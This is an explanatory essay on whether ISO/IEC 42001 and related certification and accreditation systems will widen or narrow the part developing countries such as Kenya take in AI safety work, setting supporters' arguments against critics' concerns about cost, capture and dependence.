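# Will international AI standards widen or narrow global participation in AI safety?

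## What AI management standards are and what it means to take part in AI safety

An AI management standard sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, including who is responsible for it, how staff judge its risks and what happens when something goes wrong. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it can pay an outside auditor to check its work and issue a certificate. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already hold one, and Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". If buyers and regulators come to expect the certificate, firms in Nairobi or Dhaka will need it too. That could draw developing countries into AI safety work,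 but it could also impose a cost their firms cannot afford. The outcome depends largely on what the certificate covers, who can issue it and what counts as taking part.

### Standards, laws and technical regulations

A standard is a document in which experts set down an agreed way of doing something. National standards bodies send those experts to committees, and the committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. Its standards are voluntary, whereas a law is binding and a court or regulator can punish those who break it. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) uses the term "technical regulation" for mandatory government rules on a product's characteristics or the related production methods. If Kenya banned the sale of phone chargers that run hotter than a set temperature, that would be a technical regulation. If a committee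 of engineers recommended the same limit, that would be a standard, and a manufacturer could ignore it without legal penalty, though it might lose customers.

In practice, governments borrow standards when they make law, which blurs the line between the two. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) describes how this works in Europe. The Act states in broad terms what the makers of high-risk AI must do about matters such as data governance and human oversight, and it leaves the technical detail to standards bodies. A maker who follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has cited for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law. Laws are free to read, but standards bodies earn part of their income by selling their texts. The European Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires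 free access to harmonised standards.

As CEPA explains, the European standards bodies wrote a standard for the AI Act's legal duties that is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, and published it in July 2026. The two overlap, but a firm cannot substitute one for the other. CEN, the European standards committee, did adopt ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) as a European standard in March 2026, without changing the text. The standards bodies of 34 countries must now adopt it as a national standard, but following it is still voluntary.

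### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A hypothetical lender in Nairobi makes small loans by phone. Its data scientists built a model that scores applicants from their mobile-money records, and the lender hopes to license the model to a European bank. The bank wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A management system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects faults. It contains no pass mark for the product, so the auditor does not test the model, though the lender might expect that. ISO 9001, the long-established standard for quality management, works the same way. IAF (2025), describing Canada's first accreditation in this field, likewise contrasts assessing "a single tool" with requiring policies, roles and risk controls for all the AI an organisation builds, buys or deploys.

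ISO's *Information technology* (2023) sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4, on context, requires the lender to decide which of its activities the system covers, put that scope in writing, identify who has a stake in its AI, and determine its own role, which here is both developer and user. Clause 5 requires top management to issue a written AI policy and name the people responsible for the system and for reporting on it.

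Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the substance. The lender first sets risk criteria, which define the risks it will accept. It then designs an assessment process that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when staff repeat it. Suppose many market traders, most of them women, do business through a phone line in a husband's name, so their own records look thin and the model gives them lower scores. The lender must consider the effects on the traders as well as on its own accounts, because the clause covers consequences to individuals and societies. It must also have a process for a separate impact assessment, which covers foreseeable misuse. After ranking the risks, it chooses controls (measures that maintain or modify a risk), writes a treatment plan, and has a designated manager approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

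The later clauses cover running and maintaining the system. Clause 7 deals with resources, staff competence and document handling, and clause 8 with carrying out the plans and repeating the assessments. Under clause 9, the lender monitors results, runs internal audits and holds management reviews. Clause 10 covers correcting faults.

Behind the clauses stands Annex A, a reference list of controls. Mohandas, in a guide for the association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. An online index, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, names the nine areas:

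- policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the AI life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI
- third parties

The lender need not adopt every control in the annex, even though ISO labels it "normative", a word that normally marks a binding part of a standard. The lender must compare its own controls with the list and then produce a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. It might leave out the controls on third parties because it built the model itself, but an auditor could well object that the mobile-money records come from a telephone company.

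The standard requires considerable paperwork, covering the scope, the policy, the risk process and its results, the controls, and the statement of applicability. But no clause sets an error rate or a limit on how far approval rates for men and women may differ. The lender could set that limit at two percentage points and a competitor at ten, and both could earn the certificate. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". The choice of limit still gets some scrutiny, since auditors must check that the controls follow from the risk assessment. Whether meeting these requirements makes the model any safer is a contested empirical question.

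### From standard to certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't inspect organizations or issue certificates. Certification bodies, mostly private firms, do that work, and they have to meet standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems of any kind, and ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds the rules specific to AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both in its checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist shows how an audit of the lender would proceed.

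In stage 1, the auditors review the lender's policy, risk assessment and other documents, judge whether its management system is sensibly designed and whether the firm is ready for stage 2, and write a report. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch processes and sample records to find out whether the lender follows its own procedures. If they find a major failing, the lender must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before a certificate can be issued. If that takes more than six months, stage 2 starts again. For a minor failing, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full recertification audit before it expires.

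Several rules limit what the European bank can conclude from the audit result. The auditors must warn the lender that their evidence comes from a sample. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The certificate must also carry a statement that it does not authorise product labelling, so the lender may advertise its certified management system but may not put a mark on its app that suggests its credit scores are certified.

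Another rule, which matters more for a country short of specialists, bars certifiers from consulting for the firms they certify or carrying out their internal audits. Auditors can point out that the lender has no sound way of detecting unfair refusals, but they cannot recommend a specific remedy. The rule protects impartiality, and a system without it would be hard to defend. It also means that the lender must already have someone who knows how to test a scoring model, or find and pay one elsewhere.

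Accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and there is usually one per country, with an official mandate. Kenya has the Kenya Accreditation Service (KENAS), whose chief executive called it a "checker of checkers" in The Standard's *World Accreditation Day National accreditation service highlights role in shaping future* (2024). On the Indian accreditation board's checklist, for example, the certifier notes which of its procedures meets each requirement, and the board's assessors mark it compliant or not.

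Singapore's accreditor took applications based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, before the final text was ready, according to SAC's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. Canada's accreditor also moved early. BSI (2025), the British certifier, announced in November 2025 that it was the first body to win British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI audits. BSI has an interest in giving this warning because it sells accredited audits, but accreditation does matter, because a certificate from a body that no accreditor has examined is backed only by that body's own word.

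ISO/IEC 42006 sets demanding requirements for auditors. An auditor needs a university-level education or the equivalent, four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of training in audits of this type. The auditor also needs supervised practice of at least ten audit days or three management system audits within the last five years. A team leader needs experience gained under someone who has conducted three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

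That last condition is circular for any country that has no such person. A temporary exception lets audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, count in place of AI audits until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. A country with experienced information security auditors can therefore qualify some of them to lead AI audits now. A country that starts in 2028 will probably have to bring in its first audit leaders from abroad.

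### How a certificate comes to count abroad

The European bank has no means of judging a Kenyan accreditor, but it can rely on mutual recognition, in which accreditation bodies examine one another and agree to treat each other's work as equivalent. Until recently two organisations ran this system, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories, and older guides still name them. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its announcement, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Global ACI is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand. Regional groups, including the African Accreditation Cooperation (AFRAC) and the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation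 (APAC), support the peer evaluations used in its recognition arrangement. IAF and ILAC marks on certificates remain valid until the transition period ends, which should be around January 2029.

Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers regulators and buyers a model clause for accepting certificates from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Regulators have to choose to adopt the clause, and it covers only the standards and scopes for which the accreditor has signed. An official quoted in a notice from GAA, the Kenyan government's advertising agency, therefore overstated the new framework's effect by crediting it with supporting "seamless market access" for the country's goods and services.

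Accreditation bodies gain recognition separately for each scope. Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* lists KENAS as a signatory for management system certification in general. KENAS still needed a separate extension to cover information security, which IAF's *GA Resolutions* recorded in 2025. AI management systems are also a separate scope, which APAC already listed among its own in September 2025 (APAC, 2026).

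The lender therefore has to check whether its certifier's accreditor is recognized for AI. If KENAS is, a Kenyan certifier could do the job. Otherwise the lender can use a certifier with foreign accreditation, and KENAS (2025) has a standard agreement for such certifiers operating in Kenya. The bank may not care which certifier the lender uses, but the choice matters a lot to Kenya because it determines who gets the audit fees and the supervised audit days.

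Economists and trade officials call a country's standards body, accreditation body, certifiers, test laboratories and measurement institute its quality infrastructure. It is slow to build and uses a lot of skilled labour. When KENAS assessed the product certification arm of the Kenya Bureau of Standards, the work took 129 person-days and a team that included a professor, two other people with doctorates and several engineers (IAF, 2025). The assessment covered only one institution and one kind of certification, and Kenya already had a working quality infrastructure.

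### Three meanings of taking part

People who ask whether standards widen participation in AI safety may mean any of three things.

Rule-making means having a say in what the standards contain. A country gets that say by sending experts to SC 42 through its national standards body and keeping them there long enough to influence a draft.

Market access is the ability to sell under existing rules. The Nairobi lender has it when the European bank accepts its certificate.

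AI safety capacity is the people, institutions, tools and money a country has to find, test for and reduce harm from AI. For example, a Kenyan statistician who can show that a lending model rejects creditworthy traders is part of Kenya's capacity, whether or not any standard mentions such a test.

The three kinds of participation can support one another. An engineer who tests models for a living will have more to contribute to a drafting committee, and a firm that wants to export has a reason to hire that engineer. But gaining one kind can also mean losing another. Suppose the lender has for some years paid a small group at a Nairobi university to test its model for unfair refusals. It now needs money for certification, so it ends that contract and hires a European certifier, which flies in its auditors. The lender's risk criteria call only for a yearly review of customer complaints. The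 auditors could challenge that if the risk assessment had identified unfair refusals as a serious danger, but it rated them as minor, so the documents are consistent. The lender gets its certificate and the bank signs. Kenya has gained an export, and with it market access. But the university group has lost its only commercial client, its two best testers have left for jobs in web development, and nobody now checks how the model treats the market traders.

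## The case that standards will bring more countries in

In the invented case of the Nairobi lender, Kenya gained an export and lost two people who knew how to test a model. Supporters of international AI standards expect many such gains and think countries can avoid the losses. Several work for the bodies that write the standards. In a joint statement in Seoul in December 2025, ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, promised to strengthen an "inclusive, dynamic multistakeholder community" and to promote public-private work on AI capacity building (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). Their other two commitments concern human rights and the social setting in which people use AI.

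In *How International Standards can accelerate responsible AI innovation*, ISO's secretary-general, Sergio Mujica (2024), calls standards a "universal language around AI" and expects ISO/IEC 42001 to come into general use, as ISO 9001 did. In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas, argues that standards lower costs and help reliable AI spread, though he also warns of severe gaps in skills and infrastructure. Participants at a roundtable described in the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* went further and called global AI standards "equity enablers".

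These are mostly statements of aim. In its main annual report for 2025, which is devoted to standards, the World Bank explains much more fully how a standard might help a firm in Nairobi or Dhaka. The report covers standards of every kind, from shipping containers to hospital checklists, so not all of its reasoning applies to a management standard for AI.

### How a certificate can reveal quality

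A European bank that receives an offer from an unknown Kenyan firm knows far less about the firm's AI model than the firm does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and the World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes* argues that standards reduce it. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword to its *World Development Report 2025* that where trust is low, standards "substitute for reputation".

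The argument assumes that buyers cannot cheaply judge quality themselves, that good suppliers lose sales as a result, and that a good supplier can earn the certificate at lower cost than a bad one. The third assumption is the easiest to overlook, and an example with invented figures shows why it matters.

Suppose 100 firms unknown to European banks each offer one credit-scoring model. Forty firms have built and tested their models carefully, at a cost of $60,000 each, and such a model is worth $100,000 to a bank. The other sixty have spent only $10,000, and their models are worth $20,000. A bank that cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value:

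0.4 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $20,000 = $52,000

That is $8,000 less than a careful firm spends, so the careful firms withdraw. Once the banks realise that only poor models remain, the price falls to $20,000. Banks would pay more for a good model than it costs to build, but nobody sells one. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

If the banks believe that only careful firms hold a certificate, they will pay $100,000 for a certified firm's model and $20,000 for anyone else's. A careful firm then earns $40,000 before the cost of certification, so it will apply if certification costs less than that. A careless firm earns $10,000 without the certificate and $90,000, minus the cost of certification, with it, so it will stay away only if certification would cost it more than $80,000. The banks' belief is therefore correct only if both conditions hold.

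A certificate has to be affordable, but only careful firms should be able to get it. If any firm can get one for $15,000, careless firms will buy it too, and banks will soon ignore it. If it costs a careful firm $50,000, no careful firm will apply, however good the audit.

Certification might cost a careless firm more than a careful one, because the careless firm must first do the work it skipped. If the cost is the same for both, auditors have to catch the careless firms. Suppose every firm pays a $15,000 fee and a careless firm passes with probability *p*. Before the fee, a careless firm gains $80,000 × *p* on average by applying, which exceeds the fee once *p* is above roughly 19 percent. Auditors would have to fail more than four in five careless firms to deter them from applying.

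Sales volume also matters if the cost of certification stays fixed. A careful firm with five contracts could afford to spend up to $200,000 on certification, which fits the World Bank's finding that large firms and exporters adopt standards most. But a careless firm with five contracts would gain $400,000 from a certificate, so auditors need to be strictest when the certificate is most valuable.

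The World Bank's surveys offer some support for the signalling argument. Certified firms sell more than uncertified ones, and the difference is largest in low- and middle-income countries, where a foreign buyer may have little else to judge them by. However, the comparison adjusts only for employment, capital intensity and sector. The World Bank acknowledges that better-performing firms are more likely to adopt standards, so part of the difference may come from good management that predated certification.

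An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not cover the model itself, so the European bank can infer something about the model from a certificate only if firms that manage AI well also build better models and careless firms find good management hard to fake. If a careless firm can pay a consultant $15,000 for convincing documents and staff coaching, the bank learns very little from the certificate.

### One audit in place of many

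A textile manufacturer in Pakistan told researchers that it spends about $5,000 a year on each of 15 sustainability standards and labels that foreign buyers require, or $75,000 in all. Many of them overlap, but each needs its own audit. If every buyer accepted the same $5,000 audit, the firm would save $70,000 a year. The World Bank cites this case in arguing that countries should recognise one another's certificates and bring their rules closer to international standards. Smaller exporters would gain most, since they have fewer sales to spread the cost over.

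The secretariat of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has the same concern about digital trade. According to WITA, a trade association in Washington, the central message of the secretariat's *World Trade Report 2025* is that AI can bring widely shared growth only if countries invest in supporting policies and cooperate to keep digital regulation from fragmenting. This argument supports common rules in general and doesn't specifically favor management certificates.

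The saving depends on buyers and regulators dropping their own requirements once a common one exists. A sixteenth label would only have added to the Pakistani firm's costs. A Kenyan supplier of high-risk AI might likewise have to meet both ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's separate standard for the AI Act.

Supporters of standards often point to the shipping container. Gill suggests in the World Bank's *International standards proliferate reshaping global economy* (2025) that digital standards could do for trade in services what the container did for trade in goods. The comparison is weak for ISO/IEC 42001. Port workers can see at once whether a container fits their crane, and the standard size becomes more useful to each port as others adopt it, but a buyer who receives a management certificate still has to decide how much to trust the auditor.

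### Know-how, auditors and open tests

A standard may also help a firm that never seeks a certificate. Experts have already written down a procedure, so a newcomer can follow it without repeating their mistakes. *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief by ISO staff with a disclaimer that it is not ISO's official stance, argues that standards turn broad principles into "concrete, actionable steps". The Nairobi lender may agree that AI should be fair but not know where to begin. ISO/IEC 42001 would at least give it a list of first steps.

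A standard can help a firm this way only if the text contains what the firm lacks and the firm can use it. The World Bank distinguishes knowledge that people can write down from tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside those who have it. Foreign investment often brings tacit knowledge. In Tunisia, foreign firms brought ISO 9001 and environmental standards to the car-parts industry, which has grown by 10 percent a year since 2010 and now provides 90,000 jobs. The Tunisian suppliers had customers who could show them what the clauses meant. An AI start-up with only the document would not have that help, and would have to learn how to find unfair refusals from another source.

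Demand for certificates might create local auditors, who could provide some of that help. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for ISO 9001, while Germany, with a smaller population, has more than 12,000. The argument is that as more Ethiopian firms seek certificates, more people will find it worthwhile to train as auditors, prices will fall, and still more firms will be able to afford an audit. But this cycle starts only if enough firms want certificates at about the same time, if they choose local certifiers, and if buyers abroad accept those certifiers' work. The first condition is harder to meet for AI, because a country may have many food exporters but only a handful of firms selling AI abroad. A country would need fewer AI clients to begin if its information security auditors also audited AI.

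MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of engineers, produces benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Two new ISO/IEC standards on AI testing cite its benchmarks as examples. MLCommons says that citing open tests will "democratize access", because a start-up or university laboratory can then use the same methods as a large technology company without paying for a licence. MLCommons has an interest in seeing its own benchmarks cited, but the point about licence fees holds for any open test.

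This argument bears more directly on AI safety capacity than the others. The university group in Nairobi could run an open benchmark even after the lender cancelled its contract, and nobody would need to hire an auditor. The group would still need computers, staff and a test that suits the model. A benchmark for English chatbots would not measure how the model handles loans to market traders. MLCommons asks outsiders to point out what its benchmarks fail to measure.

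### The World Bank's conditional case

The World Bank does not expect these benefits to follow wherever firms adopt a standard. In *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards*, an interview with the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, its economists said a standard can be a bridge or a barrier, depending on a country's capacity to meet it and its voice in writing it. They called it a misconception that adopting standards creates trust, and said many standards "remain words on paper" where nobody can verify compliance.

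The World Bank recommends a sequence it calls adapt, align and author. A country whose firms cannot yet meet an international standard may adapt it to local conditions, mainly for use at home. The World Bank treats this as a last resort, since local industry may weaken the standard and leave the country stuck with poor quality. Adapting also does little for exporters, because foreign buyers expect full compliance. As firms improve, the country aligns its own standards with the international ones, so that manufacturers do not have to make separate versions for home and export. It then authors standards by proposing new ones or revising old ones in fields where it has expertise.

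Countries don't have to finish one stage before trying the next. Ethiopia writes standards for teff, a local grain, while adapting foreign standards in other fields. The World Bank also urges governments to send people to international committees before they have much technical expertise, partly so that delegates learn how the work is done.

The World Bank uses South Korea as its model. The country passed laws on measurement and industrial standards in 1961, required inspection of exports from 1962, and favoured products with its national quality mark in government purchasing. It moved from following other countries' standards to helping write them only between 1996 and 2014, especially in information technology. The case is encouraging, but the effect of standards is hard to isolate because Korea was also promoting exports, subsidising industry and learning from foreign firms. The World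 Bank presents standards as one part of that larger strategy.

A country has to build its quality infrastructure throughout this sequence. At first the government usually sets up the measurement and standards bodies and offers testing and certification itself, because there are too few customers to attract private firms. Later it opens this work to private certifiers and laboratories, and eventually it mainly oversees them. The early arrangement can create conflicts of interest. According to the World Bank, the national standards body takes part in testing, inspection or certification in 94 percent of low-income countries, and the worst conflict arises when one body both certifies products and accredits its competitors. Kenya has avoided this by giving accreditation to a separate body, KENAS.

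Developing countries make up three-quarters of ISO's membership, and ISO states in its action plan for 2026–2030 that many of them need help to take part in its work and benefit from standards. It offers them training, coaching, sponsorship and partnerships with other standards bodies. But the plan's priorities are trade, food security and climate change, so requests for help with AI will have to compete with those.

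The sequence also fits ISO/IEC 42001 awkwardly. A small firm can already meet the standard with modest risk criteria of its own choosing, so a country has less need to adapt it. But this makes the certificate less useful to the European bank, which cannot tell from it how strict the criteria were. The World Bank favours standards with several levels, and it praises a Rwandan programme called "Grow with Standards" that helps small firms work towards international requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 has only one level, whereas an AI standard with several could admit beginners and still show a buyer which level each had reached.

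### What the two versions predict

Each of the five arguments would leave traces that researchers could look for.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate reveals quality | Unknown firms win contracts after certification, and their AI proves better than that of uncertified rivals | Careless firms pass as easily as careful ones, or buyers ignore the certificate |
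| One standard replaces many | Buyers and regulators drop their own audits | They ask for the certificate on top of everything else |
| The text passes on know-how | Firms change how they build, test or monitor AI | Firms write the documents and work as before |
| Demand creates local auditors | Local certifiers win a growing share of the audits | Foreign certifiers keep the work |
| Open benchmarks help small teams | Small firms and universities in poorer countries use the cited tests | They lack the computers or staff, or the tests do not suit their uses |

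The general case made by ISO and the ITU implies that most countries whose firms adopt the standards will see these gains. If the gains come mainly from signalling, they should be largest where foreign buyers know least about local firms. The World Bank's version implies that the gains will cluster in countries that already have working accreditors, certifiers and laboratories, and that elsewhere certification will bring little except expense. If countries where these institutions are weak gain just as much, the World Bank's condition is unnecessary. If even countries with strong institutions gain nothing, that would be evidence against both versions.

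The World Bank's version of the argument is hard to refute because, whenever certification disappoints, a supporter can reply that the country had not built enough infrastructure. To check that reply, researchers need a measure of infrastructure from before the results came in. The Global Quality Infrastructure Index, which ranks 185 countries, could supply one. The World Bank finds that more firms hold certificates in countries that score well on the index. But adoption also rises with income, and rich countries can afford both certificates and laboratories. A fairer test would compare countries with similar incomes and different scores. For AI, researchers could use the 2023 index, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December of that year.

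## The case that standards will raise costs and shut poorer countries out

The World Bank favours international standards, but its 2025 report also includes evidence that supports their critics. According to *Global standards drive trade but widen gap between rich and poor countries*, an article about the report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, the Bank described developing countries as historically passive "standard takers" and warned that they risk getting stuck with costly or ill-fitting technology if they keep adopting standards written by rich countries and multinational companies.

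Developing countries raised similar worries at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, used its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) to ask for "interoperability, not uniformity" and a substantive role in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. The Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, said jointly with China that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable shape it, and that countries need concrete support to put its principles into practice.

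In a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), a digital policy group for East and Southern Africa, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance said the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". The two civil society coalitions want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which richer countries carry heavier duties.

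These are complaints about who controls AI in general. Neither the South Centre's statement nor the coalitions' mentions ISO or certification, so using them to argue against ISO/IEC 42001 requires some inference. The case rests on four arguments, some stronger than others.

### Costs that fall hardest on small firms

To be certified, a company of ten people needs an AI policy, a risk process, an internal audit and a statement of applicability, just as a company of ten thousand does. Suppose certification costs a firm with annual sales of $300,000 about $30,000, and costs a firm with sales of $300 million ten times as much. The small firm pays 10 percent of its sales and the large one 0.1 percent. These figures are invented, but the small firm would still pay a larger share of its sales even if they changed quite a lot.

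Large firms may also help keep the cost high. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper by Wasi, Islam and colleagues, whose lead authors work in Bangladesh, warns that standards can become trade barriers when incumbents capture them or tie them to proprietary tools. Capture means that the companies a rule should restrain gain control of its content. This can happen without a conspiracy, because engineers from a large company will naturally propose the practices they already follow, and each proposal may be sensible. Their employer then complies at almost no extra cost, while a smaller rival has to develop those practices from scratch.

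The critics' figures on industry capture come mainly from Europe. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Of the 143 participants it counted in the main committee, JTC 21, more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 percent from academia and 9 percent from civil society. The European Commission (2025) answered that inclusiveness was a priority and that several of its officials were following the work. The campaign group later complained to the European Ombudsman, who asked the Commission how it keeps the process transparent and accountable.

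JTC 21's make-up matters because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, the EU AI Act relies on industry self-regulation more than earlier EU product law did. But counting its members doesn't show whose drafts prevailed, and JTC 21 is a different committee from SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

Standards would shut small firms out of a market if buyers insisted on certification and the firms' profit on the resulting contracts didn't cover its cost. Capture of the standard-setting process would also mean a loss of influence over the rules.

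Defenders of international standards reply that separate national and regional rules would be worse. The International Chamber of Commerce argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that national and regional technical requirements raise compliance costs for businesses of every size. Despite their warning about capture, Wasi and colleagues agree, because they think small firms suffer most from having to satisfy several incompatible regimes. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and say that firms don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

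Some of the critics accept part of this. The Global South Alliance, a coalition, complains in its written submission *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that a lack of interoperability standards locks poorer countries into one vendor's products.

But the saving from a shared standard depends on how many markets a firm serves. Suppose five countries have separate AI rules that cost $12,000 per country to meet, and a shared certificate covering all five would cost $30,000. A firm that sells in all five would save $30,000. The Nairobi lender, with its single European client, would pay $18,000 more. A firm has to sell in at least three of the countries to save money, and few start-ups in poor countries sell in that many.

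One of these critics, the Global Digital Justice Forum coalition, says in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that voluntary safety commitments have failed. It wants binding public standards, with mandatory risk assessments before high-risk systems are released and audits afterwards. Small firms in Nairobi and Dhaka would have to pay for these assessments and audits too. Differentiated responsibilities might spare them some of the burden, but the coalition does not explain how that would work for a small firm whose model can do as much harm as a large firm's.

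### Obeying rules written elsewhere

*When the framework doesn't fit*, an essay published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that most countries must obey rules they "had no hand in writing" and lack the infrastructure to carry them out. It cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, says that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the Global South.

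Both figures cover AI governance broadly, so they are weak evidence about ISO. Down To Earth reports more relevant figures from the World Bank, which show that high-income countries took part in 84 percent of ISO's active technical committees and low-income countries in 7 percent.

The same article uses the carbon price the EU now puts on imported aluminium to show how countries can be affected by rules that others make. Exporters have to measure and verify the emissions of each plant. If they can't supply credible data, the EU applies a default value, which may overstate what they emit. Mozambique sends nearly 90 percent of its aluminium exports to the EU and had no vote on the scheme. An AI supplier with no certificate could be in a similar position if buyers assume the worst about it.

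Unlike the carbon price, which is law, ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so the argument carries over only if the standard becomes hard to refuse in practice. The absent countries must also have wanted something different from what the committee wrote. If Kenyan delegates would have approved every clause, Kenya lost a say, but the text would have been the same. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points to one thing absent countries might have wanted, namely standards that work where internet connections are poor. An office in Nairobi could easily meet a clause that assumed constant online monitoring, but a rural clinic might be unable to. Kenya's loss in that case would mainly be influence over the rules, though the clinic's supplier could then lose market access.

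Participants at the ITU roundtable suggested that voluntary frameworks can make AI systems interoperable without overriding national sovereignty. The ITU also says standards developers should aim for broad participation and "equal voices in decision-making", among other things. A better reply is probably that Kenya's exporters will have to follow someone's rules anyway. If ISO doesn't set them, the EU or a large customer's purchasing department will, and Kenya is not represented in either.

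The South Centre's own researchers lend this some support. In *From Fragmentation to Impact*, Naidu and Danish (2025) argue that the large number of forums on AI has reduced the South's participation, because small delegations can't cover them all. But the shared forum they and their colleagues have in mind is the UN, where governments represent their countries. At ISO, national standards bodies represent them, and many of the experts these bodies send are employed by companies.

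A seat is also of little use to a country that can't afford to send delegates. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, in a 2026 brief for the South Centre, describe visa and travel problems even for UN meetings in Geneva and New York, and propose holding some of those meetings in the South. The standard is voluntary, so the Kenyan government need not adopt it, but that doesn't protect a Kenyan firm whose only large customer insists on a certificate.

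### Where the audit money goes

Firms in a country without a recognised certifier have to buy their audits abroad, and may well buy the preparatory advice there too. Suppose 50 Kenyan firms each spend $20,000 a year on audits and consultants, and foreign companies receive 80 percent of that. Then $800,000 leaves Kenya every year, enough to pay 20 testers $40,000 each. Kenyan auditors also lose the days of audit work they need to qualify.

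The critics also make this complaint about other parts of the AI economy. The South Centre says in *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that developing countries rely on outside partners for AI technology, finance and training, which could create new dependencies without closing the old gaps. The Global Digital Justice Forum warns of "adverse incorporation", meaning that poorer countries join the AI economy on bad terms. With audits, the worry is more about these countries' AI safety capacity than their exports.

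The argument that standards will shut poorer countries out holds only if foreign certifiers keep the work for years rather than train local successors, and if firms pay for certification with money they would otherwise have spent on local testing. The second condition is the weakest. The lender in the earlier example did cancel a testing contract, but many firms have never paid for an outside test and wouldn't start if certificates disappeared.

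A defender of standards can add that if the lender spends $20,000 on certification and wins a $200,000 contract as a result, far more money has entered Kenya than has left it. Foreign certifiers also have a reason to hire local staff, because doing so costs less than flying auditors in.

This answers the complaint about money better than the one about skills. The contract pays the lender but doesn't train anyone to audit. The South Centre wants developing countries to have "institutional capabilities to test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A certifier's branch office provides little of that capability because its auditors don't test models.

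### Whose idea of fairness

A standard can also settle what counts as a risk or as fair treatment, and the people who live with an AI system may disagree. The Global South Alliance says that trustworthiness involves democratic oversight and public accountability as well as technical robustness. Five coalitions ask for benchmarks grounded in human rights law rather than "vendor-led metrics" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which they wrote after the July meeting. They add that the "gold standard" datasets largely leave out the Global South. A South Centre research paper, *AI and the Global South* (2026), cites an analysis that traced over 90 percent of AI training datasets to Europe and North America and fewer than 4 percent to Africa.

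Credit scoring shows why the definition of fairness matters. Suppose a lender has applications from 100 city traders, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 rural traders, of whom 50 would. Its model approves 72 city traders and 45 rural ones, all of whom repay. Under a definition called equal opportunity, the model is fair because it approves 90 percent of the applicants in each group who would repay. Under demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, it is unfair because the rates are 72 and 45 percent. If the lender raised rural approvals to 72, it would be lending to at least 22 people who would not repay. A bank regulator might choose the first definition and a rural county government the second, and neither would be wrong. Regulators might also disagree about which groups to compare, since a lender in India, for example, may need to consider caste.

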